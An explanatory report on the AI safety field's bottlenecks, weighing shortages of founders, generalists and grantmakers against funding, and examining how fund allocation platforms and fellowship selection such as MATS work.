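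Kidd has founded organisations, a conflict of interest he declared, and he described the post as hot takes with less support than he would have liked. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. At the 25% a year he reported, it would become only six times larger.

A long critical reply made almost the opposite case. The critic wrote that if the aim is simply to employ more people, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large organisations can already take in many of them, though the critic thought much of the work there harmful. The critic also wanted more organisations, but only under people who had shown good strategic judgement, preferably in public writing. A safety non-profit relies much more on its founder's understanding of the problem than a company does, because it has no sales to show whether it is doing something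 useful. The critic expected that young people urged to found something would mostly end up selling vaguely safety-related training environments to AI companies.

They also disagreed about whether growth had lowered standards. Kidd thought programmes could protect quality by staying selective. The critic answered that people who fail to get in learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, which makes selection less reliable, and claimed that the median MATS participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts. Kidd pointed to better mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements, and to an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. They were partly judging different things, since the critic cared whether participants understood why AI might be an existential risk and cared little about extra skill in machine learning. Someone who had attended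 both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had more very weak participants.

Another commenter said founding an AI safety organisation is very hard without experience in the field, and could think of hardly any successful ones without a highly experienced co-founder. If that is right, founders and supervisors come from the same small group, so encouraging more people to found organisations will sometimes take supervisors away from their current juniors.

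The 2026 review of published hiring evidence found no solid data showing that founders are scarce, and its author knew of no incubator that had reported trouble finding promising ones. The author guessed that a few more founders would help, but thought it equally possible that there were enough founders and too little support for them. Catalyze Impact, which helps founders get started, has profiled several new organisations, including Luthien, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control, and Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems remain safe while running for days or weeks. Most technical organisations remain tiny, so the field may have more trouble expanding organisations than starting them.

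### Whether the field could spend much more money

The argument for organisations became more urgent in 2026, when funders began preparing for a large increase in donations from people who had made money from AI. EA Funds, which pools donations to make grants, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a new Transformative AI Fund and gave absorptive capacity, the ability to put more money to good use, as the reason. It cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to go towards managing the arrival of advanced AI, and thinks the difficulty will then be finding good uses for it.

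EA Funds concluded that "what's scarce is organizations." It argued that organisations turn money into salaries and projects, and that the field has built many courses and fellowships for individuals but done much less to help organisations start. It didn't think money could create founders, but it argued that more people would try to found something if they could get a small early grant quickly, since for most people it means giving up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. The new fund therefore concentrates on small, early grants. Large grants usually go to organisations that began with small ones, so it wanted to start before the money arrived.

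If 5% of Ransohoff's lower estimate went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year. Hobbhahn suggested that a new research group might cost up to $300,000 per person per year, including computing power and an office. At that price, the money would support roughly 6,000 people. A field of 1,100 people growing by 30% a year would take between six and seven years to reach that size.

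This probably understates how much money the field can use, because money can pay for things other than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the funder has encouraged its grantees to plan for higher salaries and bigger computing budgets. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, an established technical group, was to receive more than $70 million over two years. A few organisations can evidently take very large sums, though it is too early to know how much useful research the money will produce.

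EA Funds was also raising money when it made its argument. It had about $1 million to start with and said it could put several times as much to good use. The argument depends on a forecast of donations too. If they don't arrive, organisations that started because they were expected will compete for the money that already exists.

### The shortage of generalists

Organisations also need people to run them. In the spring of 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which provides office space and programmes for people in AI safety, described the shortage of competent generalists as one of the field's largest gaps, and said generalists were harder to find than researchers. They drew on two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They reported that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research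 job may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified.

Training was similarly uneven. Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 research fellowships but only seven programmes for everyone else, which would train around 300 people in 2026. Generalists have no equivalent of the researcher's path from course to fellowship to job, so they usually run a university group and then hope someone will hire them. Kairos and Constellation were launching the Generator Residency to fill this gap. Its 15 to 30 residents would spend three months on projects such as organising a conference or building a hiring system for small organisations. The two organisations therefore had a stake in this diagnosis, but they also had more direct experience of hiring generalists than most.

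They used "qualified" to mean having general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. For finance, legal and human-resources jobs, they thought an experienced professional from outside the field would usually be suitable. For jobs such as managing a fellowship, they wanted someone who already understood the field well enough to notice good opportunities. But few programmes teach generalists about the field, so many capable applicants will not meet that requirement.

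Earlier sources describe less difficulty in hiring outsiders. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* found in 2024 that Amplifiers were plentiful in the general workforce and that organisations often successfully hired ones with little background in AI safety, but too few were arriving to meet demand. In 2023, Hobbhahn had worried about finding operations staff before Apollo started, but then found that many good candidates wanted to enter the field. The shortage may have grown as organisations became larger, or employers may have become more demanding.

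Another 2026 inquiry gives a more mixed picture. It relied on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply, so at most seven people took part. Most of them worked in policy or field-building. The interviewers were trying to move into generalist jobs at their own expense. Nearly everyone said organisations most often filled such jobs through personal connections. One leader of a small research organisation said hiring generalists wasn't among its main problems, because it had recently found the right person through a recommendation. Others said there were enough motivated juniors but too few senior people who knew how businesses, governments and ordinary workplaces operate. Kairos and Constellation, by contrast, wanted to train ambitious juniors.

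The participants disagreed about how much an outsider needs to know. Some thought a good senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, and one described a recruit with no background in it who had greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. Another thought that even a strong project manager would struggle to manage researchers without knowing something about their work. A reader of the results doubted that anyone could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring.

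Later interviews by the same people make a simple shortage harder to believe. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. A hiring manager said that each round usually produced at least 20 candidates who looked ready for the next stage, far more than the zero to five that Kairos and Constellation described. Candidates who look ready may not do the job well, and another organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. Even so, if capable applicants are available and employers disagree about who is capable, better training for generalists will solve only part of the problem. An employer could learn more by hiring a few experienced outsiders for six months and comparing them with people from within the field.

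### Project Tailwind

The largest attempt to increase the number of organisations is *Project Tailwind*, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026. The foundation calls talent the bottleneck, but it is looking specifically for founders, because "institutions need founders". It is paying a bounty for referrals of successful founders, recruiting talent scouts, approaching candidates directly and planning pitch days with other organisations. It believes that many people, especially at the leading AI companies, could achieve more by starting their own projects. Hobbhahn had made a similar point about mentors three years earlier.

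The sums are large by the field's past standards. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders still testing an idea can receive $200,000 to $2 million for nine to 18 months, even before they set up a legal organisation. A team ready to launch can receive $2 million to $20 million, and an exceptional one $200 million or more. Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. The foundation also warns that founding takes years of intense work, and suggests that some applicants would do better to join an existing organisation or start a team inside one. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists projects that its grantmakers would like to fund, in existing teams as well as new ones.

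Tailwind could provide better evidence of how scarce founders are than anything published so far. It offers money, ideas and encouragement together, so if few good proposals arrive, capable founders probably are rare. If many arrive, a good number of people were waiting for funding or an invitation. Coefficient Giving said at the launch that it didn't know how much interest to expect. The successful applicants' previous jobs will be as informative as their number. Founders from outside the field, or from posts where they supervised nobody, can add to the supply of supervisors, while those who leave existing safety teams may have to be replaced there.

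## The view that funding decisions and coordination are what fail

A donor who wants to support AI safety has to find a project, judge whether it is worth funding, and check that nobody else is about to fund it. People who blame funding decisions think the field has money and able applicants but too few people whom donors trust to match the two. A rejected applicant can't easily tell this problem from a shortage of money.

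A funder's records can show whether it is short of money or of evaluators. In a 2023 round called Lightspeed Grants, about 600 applicants asked for roughly $150 million. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the usual standard, and guessed that more time would have turned up another $5 million to $10 million. The round expected to pay out only $5 million to $10 million, so more evaluation would mainly have added to the list of good projects without money. With $40 million, the round would have run out of approved projects at $20 million or less, and another evaluator would have helped more than another donor.

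### The claim that vetting is the constraint

The anonymous forum post that gave this view its name, *EA is vetting-constrained*, appeared in March 2019 and was about effective altruism as a whole. The writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use the movement's money and unemployed talent, and knew at least five of their founders. Grantmakers might have been rejecting these organisations because they weren't good enough, or might have lacked the time to assess them and chosen established organisations as the safer option. The writer suspected a combination of the two, but wanted funders to fix the second problem.

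The evidence consisted mostly of two cases. One startup reached the interview stage, was rejected, and learned that the funder lacked the expertise to judge its plan and had relied on its references. Another startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and still hadn't replied. The writer stayed anonymous to protect projects that these same funders might support, so this account also came from an interested party.

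Several grantmakers responded, and most of them only partly agreed. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which paid for projects that support the effective altruism movement itself, said the fund had received fewer applications than expected and would have had time to vet more. It accepted about a quarter of them. About half of the applications clearly fell short, and a closer look at the borderline ones usually confirmed the first impression. The fund lacked people to mentor applicants and seek out projects. A year later it still received only about 12 applications a round.

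A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said that funders had already made some of the easiest grants. Each new one took more work because the team was unfamiliar or inexperienced, or its plan was confusing or needed a different focus. Another reply said that senior experts were in short supply. Few staff at funders can tell whether an ambitious alignment project makes sense, so they have to ask someone who can, and hiring more staff doesn't create more of those experts. One reader objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in what they fund and rely on the strength of the founders. But an investor usually learns within a few years whether a company can sell anything, and a funder of alignment theory may never get such a clear answer.

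RAISE, a small project building an online course in AI safety, made a broader complaint about coordination the same year. *Our plan for 2019 2020 consulting for AI safety education* counted 30 organisations involved in AI safety, some of them unaware of each other, and argued that the movement lacked a "management layer" to divide the work into roles. RAISE had never had more than about two months of money in hand. After the Long-Term Future Fund turned it down, RAISE talked to one of the fund's grantmakers, came away believing that it should advise the rest of the field, and planned a year of work on that basis. A funder who thought they were that grantmaker replied that they had recommended almost the opposite, which was to work out what would make AI go well before telling anyone else what to do. Others warned that each failed attempt to rally people around a coordination scheme makes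 the next one harder. RAISE began revising its plan after the criticism.

By 2021, *How to turn money into AI safety?* had applied the vetting argument to AI safety specifically, and its writer thought that a lack of talented people wasn't the bottleneck.

### How many people make the decisions

In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 with programme leaders and advisers included. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. They also expected more than $1 billion to be directed this way during 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million for each of the 30 to 60. At Hobbhahn's figure of up to $300,000 a year for each person in a research group, each grantmaker would decide the funding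 of roughly 55 to 110 people.

Money per grantmaker is a poor measure of workload, though. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution surely took more investigation than a $2 million grant, but not 80 times more. A better sign of overload is that the former grantmaker had regularly seen plausibly good enough proposals at Coefficient Giving wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Ideas for new projects went unexplored for the same reason. This is the most direct testimony for the vetting claim within AI safety, although it comes from someone who had hired grantmakers and was writing to encourage people to become them.

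The former grantmaker also thought that more grantmakers would bring in more money, since donors give more readily when someone can find and check projects for them. If so, part of the apparent shortage of money is caused by a shortage of grantmakers.

### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety, and its early decisions have shaped much of the field. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, likes to cite MATS, which began as a students' side project. Coefficient Giving first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when the programme had no permanent full-time staff and five fellows in its first cohort. Few other funders would have accepted the application then.

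An organization that relies on one funder can lose support when that funder changes its mind. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) recorded $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue. LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects received $2.59 million. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's activities, which would then need other funding.

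Some of the gaps come from limited staff time. Coefficient Giving paused its open call for AI governance proposals partly so that its staff could spend more time looking for projects themselves. Donors' preferences can also rule out grants that a grantmaker believes in, although the former employee rarely found this a serious problem there. One critic on LessWrong thinks that the largest funder neglects theoretical alignment research, and that its size leads other donors to assume technical work is covered. The critic had met two people who burned out doing empirical work they didn't believe in because those were the jobs available. Two cases are weak evidence, but a theorist whose work doesn't interest a dominant funder will have few other places to apply.

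A rejection from a single funder is weak evidence about a project. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from a programme that funds many causes, reports that some unsuccessful applicants had good ideas that didn't suit the programme's approach, and that others were rejected because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. If there were ten independent funders, an applicant could treat one such rejection as bad luck.

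Several other funders have been less independent than they looked. Until 2023 the chairs of both the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for community projects also worked at Open Philanthropy, and a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund recalled relying on Open Philanthropy's assessments of applicants. Government money is more independent of the foundation. The Alignment Project, led by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its total is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone. UK AISI reported receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round. It shortlisted 101 applications and chose 60. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with Macroscopic Ventures in autumn 2026, offered about $10 million for work on countries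 other than the United States and China.

### Passive and active grantmaking

Grantmakers can evaluate the proposals they receive (passive grantmaking) or think of a project and look for someone to run it (active grantmaking). Kim (2026), in *And how do we fix it?*, argues that both approaches work badly because they combine tasks that different people could do.

A passive grantmaker has to decide whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicant is the right person to do it. Applicants therefore need to understand what the field lacks and be able to supply it. People who understand what the field lacks usually have senior jobs they don't want to leave, while people who could run a project well may never think of a good one.

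Active grantmaking should solve this, but it takes time, and Kim says evaluations at Coefficient Giving already take months. It also depends on whom the grantmaker happens to know. In the worst case, a grantmaker persuades someone to apply, discovers during the evaluation that they aren't suitable, and has to turn them down.

Kim wants large funders to employ strategists who work out what the field needs, and then to publish detailed plans that other people can apply to carry out. The grantmaker would then only have to judge whether an applicant can carry out the plan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already does something similar. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, and helps to find a leader if the proposer doesn't want to lead the project. Atlas Computing intends to employ people full time to identify and define problems that no existing organisation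 covers. A conversation with its founder inspired Kim's article, and Kim was developing a course for grantmakers at the time.

One reader worried that people work harder on their own ideas, but noted that AIM, a charity incubator, seems to do well by matching founders with other people's ideas. The reader also thought that someone who had studied an area deeply enough to plan for it should probably make the grants too. Kim's method seems better suited to services, events and new organisations than to open-ended research. An organiser can take over someone else's plan for a conference, but a research plan changes whenever an experiment fails, and a person who can't revise it needs a supervisor.

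Passive grantmakers can also influence which projects are proposed and how they are run. They can ask for a different budget, suggest an extra hire, or release the second half of the money only after the grantee has produced something with the first. One of Coefficient Giving's technical grantmakers spends most of the working week trying to attract better proposals by writing open calls and pitching ideas to researchers. Project Tailwind's public list of wanted projects already does part of what Kim recommends.

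Another reader distrusted references altogether and wanted funders to pay for good work after it was finished. Completed work would be easier to judge, but paying afterwards would exclude anyone who couldn't afford to do the work first.

### The rise and closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years the Long-Term Future Fund was the main place where individuals and small projects could ask for money without an introduction. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who had chaired the fund since February 2021, gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong as it grew.

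| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Money granted | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |
| Grants per 100 applications | 16 | 30 |

Bergal had replaced three application rounds a year with a system that let people apply at any time. This brought in good projects that other funders missed, but it also gave every application its own deadline. The managers typically worked three to ten hours a week on top of their main jobs. Five managers, the number in 2020, would have had one to three hours for each of the 878 applications, though temporary managers gave some extra help. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had paid for a large grant programme, collapsed in November 2022. After that, more people applied, and each decision mattered more because there was less money elsewhere.

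The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but a few very long waits raised the mean over the fund's whole history to 54 days. The fund was accepting a larger share of applications than in 2020, so the shortage of evaluators seems to have caused delays more than refusals. It also had more money to give, which may account for the higher share.

Hiring more managers was hard because people with technical expertise generally preferred to use it in their own research. When the fund took on managers Bergal considered weaker, Bergal couldn't tell how far to trust their summaries and ended up reading the applications too. Every application already had to pass through the chair, so the extra staff lengthened the queue there.

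A former manager replied that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. Busy experts had relied on personal networks, so applicants from effective altruist and rationalist circles got money easily, while the fund often missed promising people the experts didn't know. New organisations with large budgets took especially long to assess, so the fund leaned towards small grants to individuals.

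Caleb Parikh, who later ran the fund, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) doubts that "evaluator hours" are the largest bottleneck to distributing billions of dollars well. Parikh thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice important things that others have overlooked and act on them. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing research, so they rarely develop deep views about either, and past commitments make it hard for them to change direction. The fund had relied on part-time managers for this reason.

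Some of the disagreement depends on the size of the grant. Someone asking for three months' salary needs a competent answer within a few weeks, and Parikh accepts that dedicated staff are better at processing small grants. Deciding whether to spend $50 million on a neglected line of research depends much more on judgement, and a funder with poor judgement won't decide much better by taking longer. But the people whose judgement Parikh values also have the least spare time, so in practice it is hard to separate a shortage of judgement from a shortage of time.

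Parikh gives other reasons for closing the fund. Its managers had better uses for their time, and other funders now ran large programmes for individuals, policy and technical work. The fund also belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and many of the grants that Parikh was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for the charity because they went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy. Parikh began to rule out some of these grants in advance, a problem that more evaluators would not have solved.

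The managers had about $3.7 million left. They gave a quarter to the new Transformative AI Fund and kept control of the rest, most of which was to be distributed through Lightcone Commons. EA Funds could have given the new team the old name, but Parikh thought a fund's track record belonged mainly to the people who had made its decisions.

### How Lightcone Commons divides money among projects

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and was a manager of the closed fund, announced a platform where many donors can share applications, evaluators and costs. Its rules, described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), come from the S-process, short for "simulation process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) uses to distribute money that comes mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund's 2024 round was worth $19.86 million, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations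 Announcement* (2024).

Each evaluator begins by stating how valuable more money would be to each project, and how that value falls as the project receives more. Suppose an evaluator scores two projects like this:

| Project | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Beta | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The first $100,000 goes to Alpha. The second goes to Beta, which scores 8, while another $100,000 for Alpha would now score 6. The third goes to Alpha. The evaluator doesn't need to know the budget in advance, because the scores determine how to divide any amount. On Lightcone Commons, participants express the same preferences as an order of priority.

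Funders then rank the evaluators in much the same way. A funder might follow one evaluator for the first $500,000 and divide the next $500,000 between that evaluator and another. Funders can also skip the evaluators and rank the projects themselves.

When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one has $2 million, another has $1 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. If the richer funder wants the project to receive only $240,000, they split that amount into $160,000 and $80,000. The poorer funder then adds the remaining $60,000, bringing its contribution to $140,000.

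Without such a rule, each funder has a reason to wait and hope that the other pays. The rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the smaller funder in the first case pretended not to care about the project, the larger one would pay the full $300,000, and the smaller one would have $100,000 more for something else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), accepts that participants can game the system somewhat but thinks others would notice. Funders can see almost all the evaluations and simulate where their money would go. If one changes its budget or priorities, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve. A funder who then fails to pay within two months can never take part again.

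The platform also changes how evaluators spend their time. Mowshowitz had just helped to evaluate more than 200 applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where evaluators are supposed to spend about 30 hours, or nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more, sometimes several times more, and thought the process was breaking down. The round was short of money as well as evaluators' time, with many more good projects than it could fund. On Lightcone Commons, staff sort the applications first, and evaluators can ignore any outside their expertise. The platform has also imported applications from other funders, so it works roughly like the common application form that readers of the 2019 vetting post asked for.

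Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, and Lightcone charges another 3%. An evaluator whose advice directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee might persuade busy experts to take part, but it rewards them for how much money they attract, not for how well the grants turn out. No participant can veto another's grant, so one supporter with enough money can fund a strange project, but also a bad one.

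Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative list of funders came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, who has also given more than $1 billion through Coefficient Giving. Around three-fifths of the money therefore depended on two donors who were already among the field's largest, though different people would now advise Moskovitz on his share. By mid-November the funders had settled their grants, and Lightcone Commons had published a report on the round.

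Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader approved but pointed out that the field is so small that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Habryka runs the platform and is one of its evaluators, and Parikh, another evaluator, also manages another funder of the first round. A wider group of evaluators would help, and by July Habryka was trying to recruit at least ten more.

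### The expected new money, and what a crash would do to it

Nan Ransohoff's forecast of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving depends on people turning AI shares into cash. That became easier when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. At that valuation, a 0.01% stake was worth about $175 million. Nobody yet knows how many shareholders will give, when they will give, or how much will go to AI safety.

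Some of the new money will come from organisations rather than individuals. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation promises at least $1 billion over a year, but this has to cover "AI resilience", medicine, the economic effects of AI and other programmes. The first $40.5 million from its People-First fund went to 208 community organisations across the United States.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. The guide discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the guide's author. Mowshowitz worries more about where the money will go. Left to themselves, busy new donors may pick safe and familiar projects, hand the choice to cautious intermediaries who all make the same mistakes, or be swayed by people who are good at asking for money.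 A shortage of trusted evaluators could then do more harm by misdirecting money than by delaying it.

The money may also disappear before anyone spends it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the new donors have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted said that Claude put the chance at 10% and that their own guess would be higher, if anything. These are guesses, and Chen collected comments from only about five people.

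Suppose an organisation has five donors, each with a 10% chance of losing most of their money. If the risks were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000. If all five hold shares in the same few AI companies, it is closer to one in ten. A sixth donor with the same investments would hardly reduce the risk to the organisation, but several years of funding paid in advance would. Another of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter so much, since funding might be worth much less if AI had stalled. The work may be less urgent in that case, but organisations would still have to pay salaries.

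## How well fellowships and employers pick out capable people

The scarcity view and its rivals differ about the people fellowships and employers turn away. If selectors judge applicants accurately, most of those they reject would have struggled with the work and the field loses little, but it is losing researchers it needs if selectors are often wrong.

### Acceptance rates in 2026

MATS counted 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Pivotal puts its rate at around 3% and the range for similar programmes at 1% to 5%. Larkin cites estimates from May 2026 of about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program and close to 20% for part-time remote programmes. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025.

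The rates depend on what a programme counts as an application. Kidd's figure of 4.3% for MATS in summer 2025 is based on everyone who entered the first stage. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%.

Low acceptance rates also make fellowships look harder to get into than they are, because one person can apply to many. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, which have 30 places each. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but the 150 places go to 15% of the people if nobody takes two. The South African engineer who wrote *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* applied to seven programmes and received several rejections before getting into MATS.

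The same effect helps explain how acceptance rates can be so low when *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026. If every programme accepted 3% of applications, filling those places would take roughly 67,000 to 83,000 applications. The number of applicants must be far smaller, because people apply repeatedly and some large programmes accept a bigger share.

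An average acceptance rate is also a poor guide to any one person's chance. A reader of Pivotal's guide *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* suspected that a few applicants have a very good chance and most have almost none. For example, if 100 strong applicants each have a 27% chance and 900 others each have a 1 in 300 chance, the programme still accepts 3% overall.

### What a moderately accurate score can do

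Suppose, as an illustration, that 2,500 people apply to a programme and it takes the 75 with the highest screening scores. Assume also that the scores and the applicants' later performance each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them (a bivariate normal model). With a correlation of 0, the scores would tell the programme nothing about later performance, and with a correlation of 1, they would predict it perfectly.

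The best 3% on either measure are those more than 1.88 standard deviations above the average. The expected number of truly outstanding people admitted is therefore

75 × P(performance > 1.88, given score > 1.88).

At a correlation of 0.5 the probability is about 0.2, so only about 15 of the true best 75 get in.

| Correlation between score and performance | True best 75 who get in | Average performance of those admitted, in standard deviations above the mean |
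|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 75 | 2.3 |

A programme with a correlation of 0.5 would still be pleased with its fellows, since the average one would outperform about 87% of applicants. It would also be right that the great majority of the people it rejected were not among the best 75, but it would have rejected 60 of those 75. Rejection would lower an applicant's chance of being in that group only from 3% to 2.5%.

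Selection mistakes matter more when researchers differ widely in ability. If the 200th best applicant would do nearly as well as the tenth, the field loses little by missing most of the top 75. People who think talent is scarce believe that a few researchers do most of the valuable work. If so, the field loses a great deal by missing them, which gives people who hold this view the most reason to worry about selection.

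Even a programme that selects perfectly may reject applicants who meet the standard the field needs. If 250 of the 2,500 applicants could do useful research, a programme with 75 places would have to turn away at least 175 of those 250.

Applying to several programmes gives capable people more chances, provided the programmes make different mistakes. Suppose the same 2,500 people apply to five such programmes, each with 75 places and a correlation of 0.5.

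| Share of the error that all five programmes have in common | Chance that one of the best 75 gets at least one offer |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Half | 48% |
| All | 20% |

If the errors are entirely shared, the five programmes choose the same 75 people, and the extra applications make no difference. Real programmes probably share much of their error, because they read the same CV and hear from the same referees, and an applicant who interviews badly for one will often interview badly for the next.

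### How accurate selection is elsewhere

A correlation of 0.5 with job performance is a generous estimate for any single hiring method. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reanalysed decades of studies that compared hiring assessments with later job performance. They estimated an average correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews (in which every candidate answers the same questions), 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for samples of the work, 0.19 for unstructured interviews, and 0.07 for years of experience. A good combination of methods can do better than any one of them. But most of the studies were of ordinary jobs, where performance is easier to judge than it is in research.

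Research proposals may be even harder to rank. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed much more if the set had included some very weak ones. A fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants faces a similar difficulty, because after removing the weak applications it still has to choose among many good ones.

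Medical residencies are a closer comparison, since they also select people for supervised training. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared application data with assessments of new doctors in five emergency-medicine programmes and found that selection factors did not correlate with first-year performance.

### What MATS found when it checked its own selection

The best direct evidence on AI safety is a May analysis by MATS (2026) of its own applications, mentor ratings and alumni records. The results are rather unflattering to MATS, which makes them easier to believe, but the samples are small and the analysis is unsigned.

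MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) used coding scores, education and reviewers' marks to predict how mentors later rated three cohorts of fellows. The applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, equivalent to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. MATS's summary gives the figure as under 25%, but two of the three cohorts were above that.

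Even those figures probably overstate how well the formulas would work on new applicants. The calculation for each cohort included only 55 to 67 fellows, and a formula with many inputs fits so few people partly by chance. With nine inputs and 55 fellows, random data would account for 17% of the variation on average. The formula for the earliest cohort had about five inputs, and the 8% it accounted for is no better than chance.

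MATS's figures are also biased in the other direction, because only the people it admitted have mentor ratings. In the illustration above, a score with a correlation of 0.5 among all 2,500 applicants would have a correlation of about 0.2 among the 75 admitted, since their scores are all high. MATS's selection could therefore be more or less accurate than its figures suggest.

The same difficulty affects its most striking result. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), a coding test helped predict who got in, but its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS took this as strong evidence for dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS may be right, but applicants with poor coding scores generally needed some other strength to get in, which alone could hide the value of a useful test.

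MATS also let some applicants bypass its usual screen. In summer 2026 an AI model graded applications against a rubric, and the score largely decided who reached the final stage, where mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) reports on 14 applicants who reached that stage by a special route because of their coding results. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had arrived by the normal route. Another 14 applicants had failed the screen but were trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor with a separate selection process, and mentors ranked 57% of them. These groups are tiny and MATS didn't choose them at random, but they include people mentors wanted whom the usual score would have excluded.

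According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, so returning applicants made up nearly half of everyone ranked. Some had probably improved since their last attempt, and the weakest may not have reapplied. Either way, many of them would have been wrong to give up after one rejection.

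Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, even though MATS changed its selection process during that time. MATS infers that the applicant pool limits the quality of its fellows more than the selection method does, which supports the scarcity view. But if mentors rated each fellow against others they had recently supervised, the average would stay flat whether or not fellows' ability changed.

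### Why selectors trust people they know

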